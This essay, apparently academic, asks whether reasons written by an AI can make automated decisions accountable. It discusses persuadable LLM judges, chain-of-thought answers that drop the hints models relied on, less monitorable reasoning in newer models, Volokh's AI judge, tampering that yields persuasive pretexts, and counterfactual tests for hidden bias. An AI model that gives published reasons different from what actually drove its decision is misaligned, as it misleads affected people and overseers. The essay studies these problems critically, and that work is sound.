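All 20 judges were persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were swayed less on average (60 to 63 per cent) than the large open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (64 to 70 per cent).

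This differs somewhat from a mention test, because a judge is supposed to change her mind when she hears a better argument. But a party should not lose mainly because it could afford only GPT-4o. It would help to know how much the same arguments sway human judges. A low persuadability score is not necessarily good, because a judge that picks a side at random, or always picks the party it reads about first, will also score low. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models with low scores could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

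They also noticed that a model acting as judge occasionally named a winner that its own reasoning seemed to oppose. A losing party could spot that mistake by reading the decision. The influence of a better-written brief would be much harder to spot, since the judge would probably adopt the brief's arguments as its reasons, and those reasons would look sound.

### The chain of thought and the published answer

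Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025, and 217 were classified as relying on the chain of thought to reveal how a model had worked, including 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 3 of 13 on law and finance. They object to relying on chains of thought without a further check, not to reading them.

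A reasoning model writes its chain of thought separately from its final answer, and the company that runs the model can hide or summarize the chain of thought, so the person affected by a decision may never see it. Young searched both parts for words that referred to the hints. On average, the models used such words in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

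Young describes this as suppression, which goes further than the evidence. His prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it, so many replies may have been too short to mention the hint. He also counted only keywords. A fairer test would ask each model for a reasoned decision fit to publish, then check whether the decision mentions the hint.

Chains of thought may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI has reported that people are less able to monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026.

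Most of the tests on reasoning models have examined their chains of thought, which are more like a judge's notes than a published justification such as a signed opinion. If the planning committee used a model to draft its notice to the baker, the model might write in its chain of thought that the older bakery would lose customers, but mention only the vans in the notice. The chain of thought would be faithful, but the baker would learn nothing from it unless the committee published it along with the notice.

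## Could an AI's own justification hold it to account?

Suppose the town's planning committee lets a language model make its decisions. The model refuses the baker's permit and writes a notice explaining that her vans would block a lane that fire engines need. The baker appeals and submits a letter from the fire service saying it has no objection to her plans. The appeal body can check the model's claim just as it would check a claim by seven councillors. It may never find out whether the vans influenced the refusal, and scholars disagree about whether it needs to.

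### Why the source of the reasons might not matter

The argument for accepting the model's notice has three steps:

1. A forum needs reasons that it can test against the facts, the rules and past decisions.
2. It can test an AI's reasons in all these ways.
3. So it does not matter where the reasons came from.

Outsiders can test an AI's text. Mississippi's lawyers found the invented material in Judge Wingate's order by comparing it with the case file, and they did not need to know who or what had written it. But that is enough to hold an AI to account only if a forum needs nothing except testable reasons.

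Appeal courts often take a trial judge's reasons as she gave them and look for errors. Even if they suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, they review only what she wrote. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this comparison in *Justifiability and AI* to argue that people affected by an automated decision have a right to a justification, not to an account of what happened inside the machine. They also doubt that anyone can extract from a large model the reasons that actually produced its decision. They point out that doctors trust paracetamol because of trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

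The Legal Realists' view that judges tend to decide first and justify later supports the same conclusion. If they are right, it seems inconsistent to reject a machine's opinion because it was produced the same way. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, notes that people often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness and not another. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, add that an institution's reasons matter in law, not an official's private ones. A tax officer who explains a decision has to reconstruct the tax authority's case for it, whatever she personally thought of the taxpayer.

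Babic and colleagues qualify this argument in a footnote, conceding that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so a forum sometimes needs to know more than whether the reasons are good. The Supreme Court acted on that principle in the census case, when it sent back a decision even though the evidence could have supported it.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that machines should write justifications at all. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranking 100 patients waiting for a kidney puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. They want people to do the moral reasoning about whether anyone could defend such a ranking. Their argument therefore supports having the hospital, rather than the algorithm itself, defend the algorithm's rankings.

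Another of their examples weakens their argument. To show that understanding an algorithm can destroy trust in it, they imagine one that allocates organs by weighing all the proper factors but also slightly lowers a patient's chances of getting an organ if he drives a red sports car. But a patient who received only a justification citing his age, health and chance of surviving the operation would never learn that his car had counted against him.

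Even a perfect justification could not hold the model to account in Bovens's sense, because nobody can dismiss a model or ruin its career. The council that uses it can lose an election or see its decision overturned. The notice is therefore useful for accountability only if the council adopts it as its own statement and has to defend it. Cofone's *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* similarly argues that courts and agencies keep their duty to defend the reasoning behind a decision when they use AI.

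### A judge that writes every opinion

Volokh goes further than Babic and colleagues: he would let a machine serve as the judge. He proposes first testing it against people in a competition named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The machine and perhaps ten ordinary judges would write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would then read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The machine would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did.

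Volokh suggests a simple design for such a machine. For every possible result r, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, M(r), and predicts how persuasive that opinion will be, P(M(r)). It then chooses the result with the highest score. If the best opinion for refusing the bakery a permit scores 0.71 and the best one for granting it scores 0.64, the machine refuses the permit.

Volokh acknowledges that such a machine's task is "not to write a true account of why the result was reached", but his design connects the reasons to the result more closely than this suggests. If the argument about vans had been weaker, the opinion for refusal might have scored 0.60 and the baker would have won. By that test, the vans were a real reason for the result. However, they counted because the argument about them was persuasive, and an equally persuasive false claim would have counted just as much.

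Someone who tampered with the machine could also make it choose a result for reasons the opinion doesn't give, and still have it publish the most persuasive opinion for that result. Readers of the opinion would see no sign of the tampering. Volokh regards hacking as one of the main practical dangers.

### How much a persuasive opinion proves

Volokh asks what more anyone could want from an opinion than reasoning that experienced judges accept. One could also want the same judges to find an opinion for the wrong result less convincing.

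Suppose a court gets 60 of every 100 difficult verdicts right. A reader who knows nothing else about a verdict should be 60 per cent confident in it. If she then reads the opinion and finds the reasons good, her confidence should depend on how often the author can produce good reasons for a wrong verdict. The table compares two authors who both give good reasons for 95 per cent of right verdicts.

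| Author gives good reasons for | Right verdicts with good reasons | Wrong verdicts with good reasons | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of wrong verdicts | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 57 out of 73, or 78% |
| 90% of wrong verdicts | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 57 out of 93, or 61% |

The less skilled author's good reasons raise the reader's confidence from 60 to 78 per cent. The more skilled author's reasons may be just as good, but they raise it by only one point. Weak reasons are also a clearer warning when they come from the less skilled author, because only three of the 27 verdicts that this author defends badly are right.

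The arithmetic also applies to people. A brilliant advocate who became a judge might belong in the bottom row. But judges sometimes find that an opinion "will not write", which suggests that they cannot defend every result equally well. The small models that Cox and colleagues steered towards wrong answers often wrote incoherent reasons, so they may be closer to the top row. As models become better writers, readers will learn less from their opinions about whether the verdict is right, unless readers also become better at spotting flaws.

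Volokh could reply that confidence should come from the machine's record in tests rather than from any single opinion. If it gets 90 of every 100 verdicts right, a reader can be 90 per cent confident in a verdict before reading the opinion, and good reasons from the more skilled author raise that by only about half a percentage point. But a test of persuasiveness cannot measure how often the verdicts are right. Volokh proposes a different test for questions of fact, using cases where the organizers already know who is lying. For many legal questions, such as whether a law is too vague, there is no agreed list of right answers to test against.

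### What the baker loses if the vans were a pretext

If the vans really caused the refusal, the baker can overturn it by showing that the lane would stay clear. She can predict that a florist who delivers on foot should easily get a permit. And she can complain if the model later approves a repair shop with twice as many vans. Critics of AI justifications argue that she can't use the notice in any of these ways if something else caused the refusal.

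The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Cofone describes, shows why people need to find the error that matters. During much of the 2010s, Dutch tax officials used a self-learning algorithm to flag claims that might be fraudulent. It gave some families higher risk scores because of characteristics such as dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not told why a score was high. More than 26,000 families were wrongly accused.

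Suppose the authority had attached a well-written explanation to each score, and the reason given for one family's score was irregular hours at the nursery. The parents could have disproved it with the nursery's timesheets. But if the score came from their dual nationality, they would have corrected something that had not caused it, and the algorithm could have flagged them again the next year for another reason. The explanation might also have made the civil servants less suspicious of the score.

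A forum can prevent some of this by judging a decision only on its stated reasons, as *Chenery* requires of courts reviewing American agencies. The timesheets would then defeat the accusation whether or not the nursery's hours had caused it. But after *Chenery* the SEC reached the same result again on new grounds, and a language model can supply a new reason in seconds. The rule would protect the family better if the authority had only one chance to give its reasons, or if a person had to make any second decision.

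People can also predict decisions without knowing the operative reasons. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 whose courts run on a language model called Judge.AI. Citizens can ask the model for an advisory opinion before they act. The florist could describe his shop and ask for an opinion instead of working out what the baker's notice implied for him.

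This would be better than guessing from old judgments, provided the court had to stand by its answer. Otherwise an update to the model could change the result after the florist had signed a lease. He could also reword his question until he got the answer he wanted. An advisory opinion covers only the facts he thought to mention, whereas a published reason also guides people who never ask.

The complaint about the repair shop depends on whether the notice created a commitment. The notice will not constrain a model that has no memory of it. But the new committee in the original example had not written the old notice either, and the baker could still hold it to the stated reason because both committees acted for the town. Slosser and Olsen's emphasis on the institution is most convincing here. A council can promise to follow the reasons its model publishes, and an appeal body can enforce that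 promise. The commitment then exists because the council accepted it, and the council must check that later decisions keep to it.

### Sincerity and candour

Long before machines could write opinions, legal scholars argued about judges who hide their real reasons. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) calls a speaker sincere if she believes what she says and intends to say it. Candour also requires disclosure. Suppose a judge on a panel of three thinks either of two reasons would justify the result. He prefers one, but his colleagues accept only the other, so he bases the court's opinion on theirs. He is sincere because he believes the reason he gives, but he has not disclosed the one he prefers.

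The legal philosopher Martin Golding argued that whether a judge's decision is justifiable depends on how well she reasoned, not on whether she was sincere. The same argument would apply to an AI. Schwartzman accepts that a judge can give a good reason without believing it, or believe a bad one. But he thinks judges are more likely to give good reasons if they give only those they believe. He also argues that the public cannot examine and improve the actual grounds of the law if judges conceal them.

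The point about belief is hard to apply to a machine. By Schwartzman's definition, someone who says something without intending to is neither sincere nor insincere, and Volokh says much the same about AI judges. Developers could try to train a system to prefer sound reasons to merely convincing ones, but they would need some other way to tell the two apart. The point about public debate applies fully, since residents could argue about vans for years without discovering that the model's decisions protect existing bakeries.

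The critics also want more than sincerity from a machine. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment may have believed everything they wrote about precedent. If so, they met Schwartzman's standard, even though their opinions did not mention that the defendant's characteristics had influenced them.

In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon separates the obligations of candour from its ideal. Judges must not deliberately mislead readers or advance arguments they think are invalid, and they must try to make their reasoning intelligible. Ideally they would also disclose the moral and policy views that influenced them, as some critics want, but they normally have no duty to do so, even if those views decided the case.

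Full disclosure could also make decisions worse. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Justice William Brennan wanted the Supreme Court to apply its strictest test to laws that treat men and women differently. He could not find five votes for it, so he wrote an opinion adopting a milder test without calling it a compromise. Fallon thinks a duty to explain every such bargain could make it harder for judges to reach sound decisions together.

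We still have reason to ask more of a machine than of a judge. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) draws attention to chatbots that can simulate reasoning. When a person does this, others have ways to find out. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, whom Slosser and Olsen criticize, point out that we often ask officials what moved them and then examine their answers. In the census case, John Gore admitted under oath that the Justice Department did not need the citizenship data it had requested. A model will also answer such questions, but it risks nothing if its answers are wrong.

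A widely used model can also repeat one hidden bias in every town that relies on it, whereas a biased judge affects only her own cases. But a model's bias is easier to find, because a researcher can test the model on thousands of invented cases in an afternoon.

### Testing the reasons on new cases

Schauer points out that a reason is more general than the case it decides, which suggests a way to test an AI's justification. The council can treat the notice as a rule that the model refuses any business whose vans would block a lane that fire engines need. It can then check whether the model follows that rule in new cases.

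Suppose a tester invents 400 applications. The vans would block the lane in half of them, and an older bakery is already nearby in half of each group. The model refuses the following numbers of applications.

| | Vans block the lane | Lane stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| No other bakery nearby | 95 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Older bakery nearby | 96 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

The notice predicts the model's decisions well except when there is an older bakery. In those cases, the model refuses 35 more of the applicants who would keep the lane clear, so it follows a second rule it did not publish. The baker can use this result on appeal even if nobody can explain what happened inside the model. If the bottom row had matched the top one, she would have had good evidence that the notice stated the model's actual policy. She could then have used the notice to predict later decisions, even if its text had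 not caused the model to refuse her.

Some explanations of automated decisions would fail this test by design. A popular tool called LIME explains one decision at a time by fitting a simple formula that gives the same answer as the complex model in that case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a bank refuses Steve a loan, and the formula might suggest that he would have got it with a higher income. But just as a straight line can match a curve at one point and not elsewhere, the formula that fits Steve need not fit another applicant, Stacey, so she could not rely on his explanation.

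Testers find only the factors they think of varying. Nobody would have discovered that the red sports car mattered if the invented files had not included cars. A vague notice is also hard to test. If the model had written that the bakery was "out of keeping with the character of the lane", almost any pattern of refusals would have been consistent with that reason. An appeal body could therefore accept a machine's reason only if it is specific enough to write test cases for.

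### Keeping the model and reopening decisions

Tests are useful only if they are run on the model that made the decision. A council may replace its model every few months, and the baker's lawyer would learn little by testing the new one. The council should keep a working copy of the old model, along with the instructions and documents it received, for as long as anyone can appeal. As with agency rules drafted by AI, these records could expose an official who kept asking for justifications until one suited, but they would not explain the decision. If the software company that owns the model withdraws it or treats the instructions as a trade secret, the baker may not be able to use what the council kept.

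Somebody must also be able to act on the test results. The town could let the baker take the results to someone who can overturn the refusal. If they showed that the model protects older bakeries, that person could also reopen every earlier refusal near an older bakery, including those of applicants who never appealed. A court cannot easily do this after finding that a judge was biased, because it does not know which of her cases the bias affected. If the model has been stored, the council could rerun every file without the older bakery and see which results changed.

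This power may weaken as people come to trust the system. Volokh describes how a court could promote an AI from assistant to judge once human judges almost never changed its drafts. One general judgment about the AI's quality would then replace the review of each case, as when a law firm makes an associate a partner, and he sees this as a saving. But if reviewers rarely change drafts because the drafts are so well written, their agreement is weak evidence that the promotion is safe. Before relying on that agreement, a court could give reviewers some drafts that argue for a result it knows to be wrong, and count how many they catch.

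### A dissent written to order

A second AI system could write a dissent for every decision. Volokh's machine has already written the best opinion for the losing side, so it would not need a second system. If the council published that opinion with the two scores, the baker would see the strongest argument for her permit and would know she had lost by 0.71 to 0.64.

A reader could use an AI's dissenting argument just as she would use one from an outvoted councillor. But a real dissent, such as Ginsburg's in *Ledbetter*, also shows that some members of the court disagreed. A system told to dissent in every case will do so whether the decision is doubtful or obvious, so readers can't learn anything about the decision from the fact that the system dissented.

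Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared real and assigned disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). In some groups, one member really held a minority view. In others, a member played devil's advocate for the same view, in one of three versions of the role that differed in what the group knew about the member's own opinion. People who faced a real dissenter came up with more solutions, and more original ones, than people who faced any of the devil's advocates. In a related study the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

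A machine-written dissent resembles the devil's advocate, because readers know that nobody holds the view. The experiments suggest that officials who receive one with every file may soon treat it as a formality. They do not show how useful it would be to outsiders, such as lawyers searching old records for arguments, because Nemeth and her colleagues studied people in a live discussion. Belief may matter to outsiders too. Thurgood Marshall found comfort in Harlan's dissent, and it is hard to imagine him finding the same comfort in a text that a machine produced because its instructions required one.

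It would be better for a second system to decide each case without seeing the first system's answer, and to publish a dissent only if it disagreed. Its agreement would be informative only if the two systems tend to make different mistakes, so two copies of the same model would make a poor panel. Suppose again that the first system's verdicts are right 60 per cent of the time, and that the second system agrees with 80 per cent of the right ones. If it also agrees with 30 per cent of the wrong ones, its agreement raises a reader's confidence to 80 per cent. If it learned from similar data and agrees with 70 per cent of the wrong ones, confidence rises only to 63 per cent.

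### A verdict that nobody has reached

All these remedies assume that somebody can detect when a decision turns out to be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a case in which this is hardly possible. It proposes that a very powerful AI should try to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

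Yudkowsky starts with a person who wants a diamond and chooses box A, thinking the diamond is there, when it is really in box B. In a sense, that person wants box B. Yudkowsky extended this from one mistaken belief to everything people might learn, and to how their values might change as they learned it. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed.

Suppose such an AI reports that, after decades of informed reflection, people would decide to abolish inheritance. It could support the report with a record of a simulated citizens' assembly, including expert evidence, speeches, ballots and a moving minority dissent. The record might be longer and clearer than the Irish assembly's, but no meeting would have taken place and nobody would have been outvoted. Like the debate between Senators Graham and Kyl, the speeches would show only what their author chose to write,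 so they would be evidence of how the AI models people rather than of what people think.

Nobody could calculate how much confidence the report deserves either. The earlier calculation started from a known share of right verdicts, and here there are no known right answers from which to estimate that share. The persuasiveness of the AI's reasons would not help, because an AI that understood people well enough to predict their reflections could presumably write convincing reasons for many different conclusions. If its reasons convinced no one today, its defenders could reply that today's readers have not yet done the reflecting.

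Researchers could check smaller predictions of the same kind. Before a real assembly met, they could ask the AI how the members would vote after five weekends of evidence, then compare the forecast with the ballots. An accurate forecast would be a reason to take the AI's predictions about five weekends of deliberation seriously, but it would be much weaker evidence for predictions about decades, during which people might come to reason in ways that no past assembly did.

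Yudkowsky saw some of these difficulties. He wanted the AI to measure how widely its predictions varied and how far its conclusions were from anything people would now recognize as their own. He also thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from acting than to make it act. If the AI published these measurements, they would give readers some of the information a vote count does, although readers would have to trust the AI's own figures.

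Outsiders could still check the report's facts and look for gaps in its arguments. If an argument against inheritance convinced them, they could adopt it themselves, and the decision would then be theirs, with real votes and dissents. A dated copy would let later generations compare the forecast with what they had come to believe. But nobody could properly contest the report's main claim, because no forum could establish what people would have concluded. A parliament should therefore be free to reject the report without refuting it.
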